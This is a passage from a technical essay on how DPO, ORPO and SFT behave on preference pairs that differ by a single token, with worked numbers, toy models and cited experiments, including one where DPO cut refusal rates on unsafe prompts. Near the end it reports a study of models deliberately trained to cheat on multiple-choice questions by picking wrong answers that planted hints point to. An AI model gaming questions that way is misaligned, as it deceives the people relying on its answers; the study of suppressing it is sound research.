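Suppose 95% of the labels on the decimal question favour 9.9, and the frozen model gives "9" a probability of 0.3 and "11" a probability of 0.6. With β = 1, the model that minimises the loss makes "9" 9.5 times as probable as "11". With β = 0.1, it makes "9" about three trillion times as probable, so the frozen model hardly limits the result when β is small. If all the labels agree, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. SFT on answers with the same 5% of errors would instead settle at an error rate of 5%.

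### The cancellation and its limits

In a near-identical pair that ends at the diverging position, the margin equals the logit of "9" minus the logit of "11". The frozen margin reduces in the same way, so the quantity inside the DPO loss is

β × [(z_9 − z_11) − (frozen z_9 − frozen z_11)]

The probabilities of the prefix tokens cancel out of the DPO loss. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive the matching result for the gradient in *TAB-PO*. At each position before the answers first differ, both have the same token after the same text, so the gradients of their log-probabilities are identical. DPO subtracts one from the other, so they cancel. This argument doesn't assume that the logits in each context can change independently, so it also applies to a network that shares its weights across contexts.

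The shared prefix cancels in any preference loss that depends on the model only through the margin. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes this general family, which includes DPO, IPO and SLiC.

Under SFT, the final "9" received 38% of the push on the reference tokens in the seven-token example, and the decisive token in a 500-token solution would receive about 2%. Under DPO, the decisive token receives all of the push on the chosen side in both cases.

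The cancellation also means that DPO does not directly raise the probability of a prefix the model seldom writes. Fodeh and colleagues point out that uncertainty left over from SFT can remain uncorrected in such a prefix. If the prefix has a probability of 0.001, DPO can make "9" almost certain to follow it, but the reference answer will still have a probability of only about 0.001. Training can still change the prefix's probability through shared weights, but the loss does not control whether it rises or falls.

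DPO therefore depends on earlier SFT to teach the form of the answer, though that may not take much data. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of SFT data, up to 208,000 examples, before training with each of eight preference losses. About 10% of the data was enough to reach at least 95% of the performance they got with all of it.

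After the two answers diverge, the gradients of later tokens don't cancel, even where the words are the same, because each token follows different text. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that giving tokens equal coefficients in the loss doesn't give them equal gradients. If a worked solution has a faulty step in the middle, DPO on the full text would spread its signal over everything from that step onwards. Step-DPO, a variant that *GAW-PO* (2026) describes, instead finds the first incorrect step and compares a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same correct prefix.

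Fodeh and colleagues tested DPO on pairs of answers that were mostly alike. Their models extracted facts from text and wrote them as structured records, in which most tokens are punctuation and field names. Only about 20% of the tokens in records extracted from a set of clinical messages, and 13% in those from a set of scientific abstracts, determined whether a record was right. The rejected answers contained realistic errors, such as a label that the SFT model often confused with the correct one.

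Plain DPO after SFT did little to improve F1, a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed and spurious items. Across six models, it changed F1 for the main clinical labels by between −5.1 and +3.4 points, averaging about −0.6, and raised F1 for relations in the abstracts by about 0.6 on average. The paper's method, which adds an SFT term for tokens of the good answer to which the model assigns low probability, scored 4.5 points higher than SFT on the clinical labels and 7.9 points higher on the relations.

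These results are consistent with the cancellation, since most of the pairs presumably continued well past the first difference and some had a whole record added or removed. They also suggest that contrast alone may not be enough when the model is unsure of the good answer too. The ablations varied the strength and threshold of the added term but always kept the preference loss, so they don't show how much each contributes.

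### One step of DPO and one step of SFT

Ren and Sutherland show that DPO's error signal at each position is an SFT signal for the chosen answer minus an SFT signal for the rejected one. Both signals are multiplied by β × (1 − a), where a is σ(β × (margin − frozen margin)). If the model already separates a pair much better than its frozen copy does, a is close to 1 and the pair contributes little to the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

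Take the diverging position with 0.3 on "9", 0.6 on "11" and 0.1 on one other token. SFT on the reference answer would change the three logits by +0.7, −0.6 and −0.1, and SFT on the flawed answer would change them by −0.3, +0.4 and −0.1. Subtracting the second set from the first leaves +1, −1 and 0. If the model still equals its frozen copy and β = 1, the multiplier is 0.5. One step of size 1 on free logits then gives:

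| Token | Before | Logit change, SFT | After SFT | Logit change, DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9" (right) | 0.30 | +0.7 | 0.59 | +0.5 | 0.52 |
| "11" (wrong) | 0.60 | −0.6 | 0.32 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Other | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 |

Either step corrects the ranking, and SFT moves both numbers further, so comparing the two steps at this position alone gives no reason to prefer DPO.

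In the earlier free-logit example with the unlikely prefix, the SFT step also raises the prefix's probability from 0.001 to about 0.07, which makes the flawed answer roughly 40 times as probable, up from 0.0006 to 0.023. The DPO step doesn't change the prefix's probability, so the flawed answer falls to about 0.0004. But the reference answer only reaches about 0.0005, compared with 0.04 after the SFT step. A user would hardly ever see either answer from the DPO model, which is an improvement only if whatever it writes instead is better.

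DPO also lowers the probability of the labelled error when that error is not the most probable wrong token. In the earlier example, where "9" and "11" each start at 0.05 and a third token has 0.9, an SFT step raised "11" to 0.09. A DPO step lowers "11" to 0.03 and raises "9" to 0.08. The third token still has a probability of 0.89, and if it is also wrong, this pair does not train the model to suppress it.

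Whether DPO's push lasts longer than SFT's depends on β. It doesn't with β = 1, where "11" still has a probability of 0.08 after ten steps of DPO, compared with 0.04 after ten steps of SFT. With β = 0.1 and a step size ten times larger, the first change in each logit is still 0.5, but ten steps of DPO bring "11" down to about 0.0006. SFT with step size 1 took about 600 steps to reach that level. SFT's push fades as "9" approaches certainty, whereas DPO's fades only as β times the gain in the margin becomes large. At β = 0.1, DPO's push is still half its original size when the odds of "9" against "11" have improved 60,000-fold.

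This persistence does no harm when the logits are free parameters. In a real network, though, Razin and colleagues found that the chosen answer can lose probability while the margin grows.

### When the frozen model prefers the error

DPO measures improvement over the frozen model, so its loss can fall a long way before the right answer ranks first. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". In its example, β is 1, the frozen model's margin is −3 and the current model's margin is −1. The current model still prefers the wrong answer, but because the margin has improved by 2, the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

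Chen and colleagues show that if the frozen model favours the rejected answer by c in log-probability, the ranking becomes correct exactly when the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues for five passes over the data. At its lowest validation loss, before it began to overfit, the trained model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the frozen model ranked wrongly.

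Near-identical pairs should be much easier to correct, because c depends on the odds at a single token. In the decimal example c is 0.69, so with β = 0.1 the loss only has to fall from 0.693 to 0.659. Even if the frozen model's odds for "11" were 999 to 1, a loss of about 0.41 would be enough. For two long answers with different wording, c can easily reach 50, and the loss would then have to fall below 0.007. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones. They didn't examine pairs with a long shared prefix, so the advantage for near-identical pairs is an inference from the formula.

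Yuan and colleagues propose treating a negative frozen margin as zero. For the decimal pair, this raises the initial multiplier from 0.5 to 0.67, and the first step gives 0.59, 0.31 and 0.10, almost the same as SFT. In their comparison on ordinary preference data, the trained model ranked 60.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% with DPO. They acknowledge that the change also strengthens training on mislabelled pairs. If an annotator mistakenly marked 9.11 as the better answer, a frozen model that gave it the lower probability would no longer reduce the mistake's effect.

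### ORPO, which combines SFT and contrast

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) to teach the form of an answer and the preference in a single stage. It needs no frozen model, which saves memory and halves the number of forward passes per batch. The loss is

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ × L_OR

L_OR = −log σ(log [odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)])

with odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y)). Because ORPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, P(y) here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the sequence probability. Hong and colleagues set λ, the weight of the contrast, between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

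The gradient of the odds term has two factors. One sets the overall strength and shrinks towards zero as the odds increasingly favour the chosen answer. The other sets the direction, raising the log-probability of the chosen answer with weight 1 / (1 − P(chosen)) and lowering that of the rejected answer with weight 1 / (1 − P(rejected)). Hong and colleagues write that these denominators amplify the gradient when P is low, but they amplify it when P is high, since 1 / (1 − P) grows as P approaches 1.

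The two weights usually differ, so the terms for the shared prefix don't fully cancel. With the seven token probabilities from the start of the running example, P is 0.740 for the reference answer and 0.775 for the flawed one. This gives weights of 3.85 and 4.44, and each prefix token gets a net weight of 3.85 − 4.44 = −0.59. The odds term pushes the prefix's probability down while the flawed answer is more probable, and up once the reference answer becomes more probable.

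This leftover has little effect on a short answer. With λ = 0.1, it offsets only about 3% of the SFT term's upward push on each prefix token. In a 500-token answer with an average token probability of 0.93, the leftover weight on each prefix token is about 2% of the weight on the decisive token, but the prefix has 499 tokens.

Averaging causes a separate problem when the answers differ in length. If the tokenizer splits "11" into two tokens, each prefix token has a weight of one seventh in the reference answer's average and one eighth in the flawed answer's. The prefix terms would then not cancel, even in a loss on the plain difference of averages.

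ORPO's SFT term trains the prefix on purpose, so the incomplete cancellation is hardly a defect there. When Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M with λ = 1 on the dialogues from their pilot study, the chosen answers gained about as much log-probability as under SFT alone, while the rejected answers lost some. This is direct evidence that adding a contrast can stop both answers from becoming more likely together, though the experiment used ordinary pairs and a very small model.

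Gorbatovski and colleagues later asked whether combining the two stages helps. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one preference dataset in several ways and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers and the score corrects for length:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8% |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO's odds term alone | 24.1% |
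| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% |

The odds term worked best after a separate SFT stage, where it roughly matched DPO. In another experiment, adding a scaling constant like DPO's β to the odds term improved results by a further 3.5 points.

They then compared eight losses, tuning the settings for each. It made no consistent difference whether a loss scored answers by odds or by their change from a frozen model. It mattered more whether the loss compared the two answers with each other (pairwise) or pushed one up and the other down separately (pointwise). The pairwise losses DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO did better on an 8B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model. Neither kind was clearly better on a 3B model, and nearly every loss did well on an easy summarisation task.

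The proposed explanation is that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together. A shared prefix allows this kind of shift, because making it more probable raises both DPO rewards equally. That doesn't change a pairwise loss on those rewards, but a pointwise loss will push the prefix's probability up or down unless its upward and downward pushes happen to cancel. The experiments used ordinary preference data, so they don't show how much this matters for near-identical pairs.

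### Training a reward model first

The older method trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning. The reward model is usually the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a whole answer. Its loss, as Rafailov and colleagues describe, is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the same Bradley–Terry formula with a learned score. The reinforcement learning step then penalizes the model being trained for moving away from the frozen model.

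For a near-identical pair, the result depends on whether the reward model gives different scores to answers that differ by one token. If it scores them equally, the ideal result of the reinforcement learning keeps the frozen model's odds, and "11" stays twice as probable as "9". With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, the ranking reverses if the reward for 9.9 exceeds the reward for 9.11 by more than about 0.07. A reward model built from an SFT model that gets the comparison wrong might inherit the error and reward 9.11. But Yuchi and colleagues trained probes that could often read off the larger number from models that wrote the wrong one. The reward model's new layer is a similar kind of readout, so it might also get the comparison right.

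## When the preferred answer loses probability too

DPO trains the margin between the two answers, which can grow even as both become less likely. Suppose "The larger number is 9.9" starts with a probability of 0.12 and "The larger number is 9.11" with 0.17, and training takes them to 0.06 and 0.01. The right answer is now six times as likely as the wrong one, and the DPO loss has fallen. But the model writes the right sentence half as often as before, and 0.22 of the probability has moved to other answers.

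Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, where training lowers the loss but the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one (such as "9.9 is larger") and catastrophic if they are much worse. Earlier papers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, the length of the answers or the SFT stage. The effect remained when Razin and colleagues removed most of these possible causes.

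### One prompt and one token

They used a dataset of statements with which the model must agree or disagree in a single token. After one pass of SFT on the chosen tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly picked prompt. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
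|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

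The largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, 0.96, was harmless because the probability went to versions of "yes" with different capitalization or a space in front. The harmful falls occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

Most of the chosen tokens started with a probability close to 1, so they could fall much further than they could rise. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma's "No" started at 0.65 and still fell. The effect also appeared in models that had skipped SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO.

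### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested a setting closer to real safety training. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had each model write two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers were the same type, a reward model picked the preferred one.

DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off against helpfulness can't explain the drops.

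Both models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and that probability moved to answers that complied. Training separately on pairs of two compliant answers had the same effect. The two refusals in a pair were alike in meaning but not necessarily in wording, so these pairs are not near-identical in the way "9.9" and "9.11" are.

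### A toy with two-number vectors

The output layer computes a token's logit as the inner product of the hidden state and the token's output vector, which is its row in the matrix W. If training can change only the hidden state, DPO moves it in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. Razin and colleagues show that logits rise most for the tokens whose output vectors have the largest inner product with this difference, and the chosen token may not be one of them.

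A toy with three tokens and vectors of two numbers is enough to produce the effect. Let the output vectors be (1, 1) for the right token, (1, 0) for the wrong token and (−1, 2) for a third token. With a hidden state of (2.89, 2.89), the logits are 5.78, 2.89 and 2.89. The right vector minus the wrong one is (0, 1), so DPO increases the second number of the hidden state and leaves the first alone:

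| Hidden state | Right | Wrong | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.89, 2.89) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (2.89, 3.89) | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| (2.89, 4.89) | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| (2.89, 5.89) | 0.47 | 0.001 | 0.53 |

Each unit of movement adds 1 to the right token's logit, 0 to the wrong token's and 2 to the third token's. The margin between the right and wrong tokens therefore grows by 1 each time, as the loss requires. At first the right token loses almost no probability, because the wrong token's loss offsets the third token's gain. Once the wrong token has almost no probability left, the third token's gain comes from the right token.

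The subtraction removes whatever the two output vectors have in common. "No" and "Never" presumably share a large component that represents negation, so the remaining direction may have little to do with saying no, and "Yes" can lie along it. For "9" and "11", the shared component might be something like "a number that fits here", and the remaining direction could favour other digits, or tokens that aren't numbers. Anyone could check this without training, in any open model, by ranking the vocabulary along that direction.

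The toy model keeps the output vectors fixed. If they were trained too, the right token would gain probability. DPO would add a multiple of the hidden state to the right token's vector and subtract the same multiple from the wrong token's. The squared length of the hidden state is about 16.7, so a step of a given size on the output vectors would raise the right token's logit by 16.7 for every 2 that the same step on the hidden state adds to the third token's. In a real network, both kinds of change happen and the hidden state depends on nearly all the weights, so the toy model proves that displacement is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

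### A similarity score that skips the last token

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar two answers look to a given model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

S⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The exact expression gives each pair of hidden states its own coefficient between −2 and 2. In practice, these coefficients were mostly positive, so the score sets them all to one. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability.

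To test this prediction, the researchers sorted a preference dataset by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five levels, and trained on each group separately. As predicted, the chosen answers lost more probability in higher-scoring groups, and they gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict these losses.

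For two answers that differ only in the last token, though, the score is zero, whatever those two tokens are. The hidden state that predicts a token depends only on the text before it. "The larger number is 9.9" and "The larger number is 9.11" therefore use the same seven hidden states, so S⁺ equals S⁻ and the two terms cancel. Whether the right answer gains or loses probability then depends on the output vectors, as in the toy example.

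Small changes to the example make the score non-zero. If the tokenizer splits "11" into two tokens, the flawed answer has an eighth hidden state, h₈, and the score becomes S⁺ · h₈. This is probably positive, since more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states of paired answers were positive for Llama 3 8B on one dataset. The prevalence of positive inner products also explains why high-scoring pairs often have a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. An end-of-answer token would also make the score non-zero, because its hidden state comes after the number.

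### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland trace the fall to the softmax function. They consider what happens when training pushes down a token that is already unlikely. A negative gradient step reverses the SFT step, so it lowers the rejected token's logit by 1 minus its probability and raises every other logit by that token's own probability. Here is one such step of size 1 on free logits, with invented probabilities:

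| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.89 |
| Chosen token | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.06 |
| Another token | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.05 |
| Rejected token | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability was only 0.01 before the step, yet the chosen token's probability has dropped by almost half. The step moved probability from nearly every other token to the one that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token's probability must fall and that the probability of the most likely token other than the rejected one must rise. The remaining tokens' probabilities tend to fall, and to fall further when the rejected token was less likely to begin with, but this is not guaranteed.

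In their experiments with DPO on existing preference datasets, every type of answer they tracked lost probability, including rephrasings of the chosen answer. To find where the probability went, they looked at the most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, faster than the chosen answers' had risen during SFT. So the predictions became more peaked. But the model predicts each of these tokens from the preceding words of the chosen answer, not from the previous top tokens, so together they don't necessarily form a text the model would write.

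At the position where a near-identical pair diverges, the squeezing effect cancels. DPO also pushes the chosen token up in the same context, which lowers the logits of all tokens other than the chosen and rejected ones by exactly as much as the negative push raises them. In the example above, the net changes are +1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for the other two, and the chosen token's probability rises to 0.23. Squeezing happens only in contexts that the rejected answer reaches and the chosen one doesn't. With a tokenizer that splits digits, this applies to the second "1" of 9.11. If two long answers diverge after a few words, it applies to almost the whole rejected answer.

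### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a general condition for the fall. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g⁻ that of the rejected answer's. After one small DPO step,

Δlog π(chosen) ≈ C × (g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻)

Δlog π(rejected) ≈ C × (g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻)

where C is a positive number that combines the step size with DPO's weighting of the pair. The chosen answer loses probability when g⁺·g⁻ is larger than g⁺·g⁺. If g⁺·g⁻ is larger than g⁻·g⁻ instead, both answers gain. Either way the margin can't shrink. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

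The same inner product determines whether SFT on the preferred answer also makes the other answer more likely. When SFT raises the probability of both answers in a pair, DPO may lower both, but only if the inner product is large compared with g⁺·g⁺.

A shared prefix makes the inner product large but doesn't make the preferred answer lose probability, at least with free logits. The prefix adds the same amount, P, to all three products. With the usual probabilities of 0.3 on "9", 0.6 on "11" and 0.1 on another token, g⁺·g⁺ is P + 0.86, g⁺·g⁻ is P − 0.44 and g⁻·g⁻ is P + 0.26. P cancels in both equations, so the reference answer gains 1.30 × C and the flawed answer loses 0.70 × C, however long the prefix is.

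Shared words *after* the difference can lose probability. Compare "9.9 is the larger number" with "9.11 is the larger number", and suppose that "is" has a probability of 0.95 after "9.9" and 0.90 after "9.11". DPO pushes "is" up by 0.05 in the first context and down by 0.10 in the second, because the push is stronger on a less probable token. The contexts are so similar that each push affects "is" in both, which leaves a net push of −0.05 on a correct word. Yuan and colleagues prove that this happens at every shared position after the difference if the shared words are at least as likely after the right token as after the wrong one. A longer shared ending therefore lowers the probability of the chosen answer further. For the decimal question, a sentence that ends with the number should make better preference data than one that begins with it.

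They tested this by training GPT-2 small, a very small model from 2019, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gained probability when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It lost some probability when both answers ended in "sentiment", and more when they ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

The first of these results seems to conflict with the finding by Razin and colleagues that chosen tokens lost probability in single-token answers. The theories differ because Yuan and colleagues freeze the hidden states and train only the output layer. In the toy example, that change helps the right token. The experiments differ in the models, the tokens and the number of prompts, and Razin and colleagues report the lowest probability reached during training. I don't think we can tell from the published results which outcome is typical for a pair like "9" and "11".

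The accounts also differ about where the probability goes. Gradient entanglement gives a condition for the fall but doesn't identify which outputs gain probability. Squeezing moves probability to whatever was already most likely. In the toy example, the right token starts as the most likely but loses probability, while a token that started at 0.05 gains it because of its output vector. Ren and Sutherland nevertheless regard the two analyses as consistent, and for ordinary pairs several of these effects could operate at once. For a pair that differs only in its last token, squeezing and the prefix's part in the entanglement both cancel, so the output vectors are the most likely cause of any fall.

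### The role of negative updates over a training run

All three accounts describe a single step. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2026) that applying the squeezing account to a whole DPO run can be misleading, because the positive and negative parts of the loss interact as the model changes.

They took the finished model's answers to held-out prompts and calculated, at each saved checkpoint, whether each part of the DPO gradient moved the model towards those answers or away from them. The positive part raises the probability of chosen answers, and the negative part lowers the probability of rejected ones. If squeezing shaped the outcome, the negative part should have moved the model towards the final answers.

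On prompts from the training distribution, it showed no clear sign of doing so, and most of the effect came from the positive part. On helpfulness prompts from a different dataset, the positive part contributed most early in training while the negative part worked against it, and later the two swapped roles. The pattern appeared in both Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3 1.7B. In two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the negative part mostly worked against the positive part throughout training.

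When the researchers removed the negative part early in DPO, or the positive part late, the model's win rate fell, so each part was apparently useful at that stage. A version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the positive to the negative part beat the standard version on the three models they tried.

This is a reason to be careful with any forecast based on one step, including the toy example's. It doesn't refute likelihood displacement, because the method measures movement towards the final model's answers, not the probability of the chosen ones. It would measure that movement in the same way even if the final model had made the chosen answers unlikely.

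### Whether near-identical pairs make good training data

Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should select pairs whose answers are clearly distinct. Other researchers recommend something that looks like the opposite.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, start from the idea that a model learns from every difference between the two answers, including irrelevant ones such as tone or emojis. They score a pair by how much of the difference is useful:

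DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the gap between the two answers' scores from a reward model, e is their edit distance in tokens, and p is the size of the gap between their log-probabilities. DCRM stands for distance-calibrated reward margin. Across many training sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward gap alone and −0.51 for edit distance.

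They then used the score to re-pair existing answers. For Llama 3.2 1B, trained on answers written by Mistral 7B, this raised the win rate from 19.4% to 21.7%. For Llama 2 7B, trained on its own answers, it made almost no difference (22.4% both times). Two sampled answers that are very close usually have no important differences. Choosing pairs only for their small distance, and ignoring the reward gap, lowered Llama 2's win rate to 14.8%, not far above the 12.6% it had before this training.

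Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, went much further towards near-identical pairs. They split the worked solutions in GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset, into steps. To make a rejected version of a step, they replaced each digit with a random one and left everything else alone, so that "3 × 4 = 12 eggs" might become "7 × 1 = 58 eggs". DPO on these pairs followed SFT on the correct steps:

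| Falcon2-11B | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra, not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.7% | 31.5% |
| SFT | 55.4% | 30.7% |
| SFT, then DPO with changed digits | 58.9% | 35.0% |
| SFT, then DPO with steps written by Llama 7B | 56.1% | 30.7% |

The steps from Llama 7B also had their digits changed, so the last two rows differ mainly in whether the rejected step kept the wording of the correct one. Keeping the wording worked better on both tests. The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions and AQuA has only 254, so sampling error is about 1.4 points on each GSM8K score and 3 points on each AQuA score. These gains are therefore encouraging but not overwhelming. The DPO models also trained for longer than the SFT model, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference between them comes from the contrast and how much from the extra training.

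These findings conflict less than the advice does. The pairs that caused the problem in the refusal experiment were similar in *quality*, since both answers refused or both complied. The reward gap in such a pair is likely to be small, so DCRM would also give it a low score. The pairs that Huang and Goyal favour still differ considerably, with an average edit distance between 339 and 458 tokens even after re-pairing. For the pairs with changed digits, Lahlou and colleagues report accuracy, which can rise even if the correct steps lose probability. The theory of Yuan and colleagues would predict some loss of probability on words like "eggs" that come after the changed digits.

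The DCRM and CHES scores conflict for a pair such as 9.9 and 9.11. With an edit distance of 1, the pair would get a DCRM score dozens of times the average for ordinary pairs, provided the reward model correctly identifies the larger number. But its CHES score of zero is probably high compared with ordinary pairs of similar length, most of which should score below zero, so a strict CHES filter would remove it. I would trust DCRM here because the zero does not depend on the two tokens that differ, though neither paper reports training on pairs like this.

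### Remedies

For pairs that differ only at the end, the remedy in Iterative RPO looks like the best of those proposed. It adds a likelihood term (the SFT loss on the chosen answer) to the DPO loss. In the toy example, SFT initially moves the hidden state along (1, 0), which lowers the third token's probability and very slightly raises the wrong token's. DPO moves it along (0, 1), which shifts probability from the wrong token to the third. Moving one unit in each direction brings the right token's probability to 0.96 and the other two to 0.02 each. The likelihood term also raises the probability of the shared prefix, which DPO leaves alone.

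It is difficult to choose the weight on the added likelihood term. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that with common settings (β = 0.1 and a weight of 1), this term pushes the chosen answer up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. DPO's push also fades as the margin grows, while the weight on the likelihood term stays constant. In their plots of the loss, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's problem in place, and a weight of 10 favoured moving far from the frozen model.

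Their calculation applies to a likelihood term summed over the answer. Iterative RPO averages the term over tokens, which in a 500-token solution would cut its weight on each token to 0.002, while DPO's initial weight on each token is 0.05. The same nominal weight can therefore dominate the loss when the term is summed but hardly matter when it is averaged.

Cho and colleagues propose limiting how much training can reduce the loss by suppressing the rejected answer. In the DPO formula, they replace the rejected answer's probability with a mixture of λ times its current probability and (1 − λ) times its probability under the frozen reference model. The mixture can't fall to zero, so eventually the loss can only be reduced further by raising the chosen answer's probability. For a single pair, they prove that if every step lowers the loss, the chosen answer's probability never falls below (1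 − λ) times its starting value, so with λ = 0.5 it can fall by at most half. The mixture also keeps the chosen and rejected answers' gradients from cancelling on their shared prefix. The first step pushes the prefix's probability up with (1 − λ) times the weight it puts on the chosen answer.

Filtering by CHES score did best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, and refusal rates rose. A likelihood term on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less. The filter discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Because the score doesn't depend on the last token, the filter also can't distinguish good near-identical pairs from bad ones.

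Another approach is to train on-policy, with answers sampled from the model itself. A rejected answer that the model might really have written is not very unlikely, so pushing it down should squeeze less. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, compared four combinations on mathematics problems, using two Baichuan2 models. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table gives the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks:

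| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

On-policy pairs gave the best results for both models, but for the larger one, fully off-policy pairs scored less than a point lower. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using on-policy answers, because GPT-4 picked the on-policy pairs as the best and worst of eight attempts, which probably made the contrast cleaner. Huang and Goyal also found that Llama 2 did better with its own answers (22.4%) than with pairs from two other models (14.1%), but Llama 3.2 did slightly better with answers from Gemma 2 than with its own.

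On-policy data does not keep the preferred answer from losing probability when the two answers are equally good. The models being trained had generated the refusal pairs that did so much damage. When Razin and colleagues instead used human-labeled answers from a range of other models, the chosen answers gained probability and refusals did not drop.

Developers can also reduce how strongly training pushes down rejected answers. Yan and colleagues gave the preferred and rejected answers separate β values and lowered the one for the rejected answer. This beat plain DPO on mathematics, but on a poetry task the results got worse once the rejected answer's β went below about 0.08, with the preferred answer's β fixed at 0.1.

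Ren and Sutherland suggest a stranger fix, which is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This deliberately makes the rejected answers likely, so that DPO no longer has to push down improbable ones. Before DPO, the resulting model lost slightly more often than it won against one with ordinary SFT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3.

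A model that gets the decimal question wrong hardly needs this extra step. If it gives "11" a probability of 0.6, the flawed answer is already likely whenever the model writes the prefix, so sampling will produce both the preferred and the rejected answer. The extra step makes more sense for rejected answers that someone else wrote, such as one with random digits.

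## Whether the problem calls for preference pairs

The behaviour of SFT on near-identical answers looks like a reason to follow it with preference-based training. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. SFT on good answers leaves the wrong token likely after the shared prefix.
2. The wrong token's remaining probability makes the model's outputs worse.
3. A training signal against the flawed answer fixes this.
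4. Comparisons between answers are the best source of that signal.

Premise 4 is the weakest, because developers can also correct single tokens or have a program check the model's sampled answers. The other three premises hold only in some settings.

### Whether SFT leaves the error likely

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested SFT on an error that they had deliberately trained into two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Both models had learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by choosing a wrong option when a hint in the prompt pointed to it, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed it. The SFT data was 1,000 other questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. In the example printed in the paper, the cheating solution and the correct one open with the same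 two sentences.

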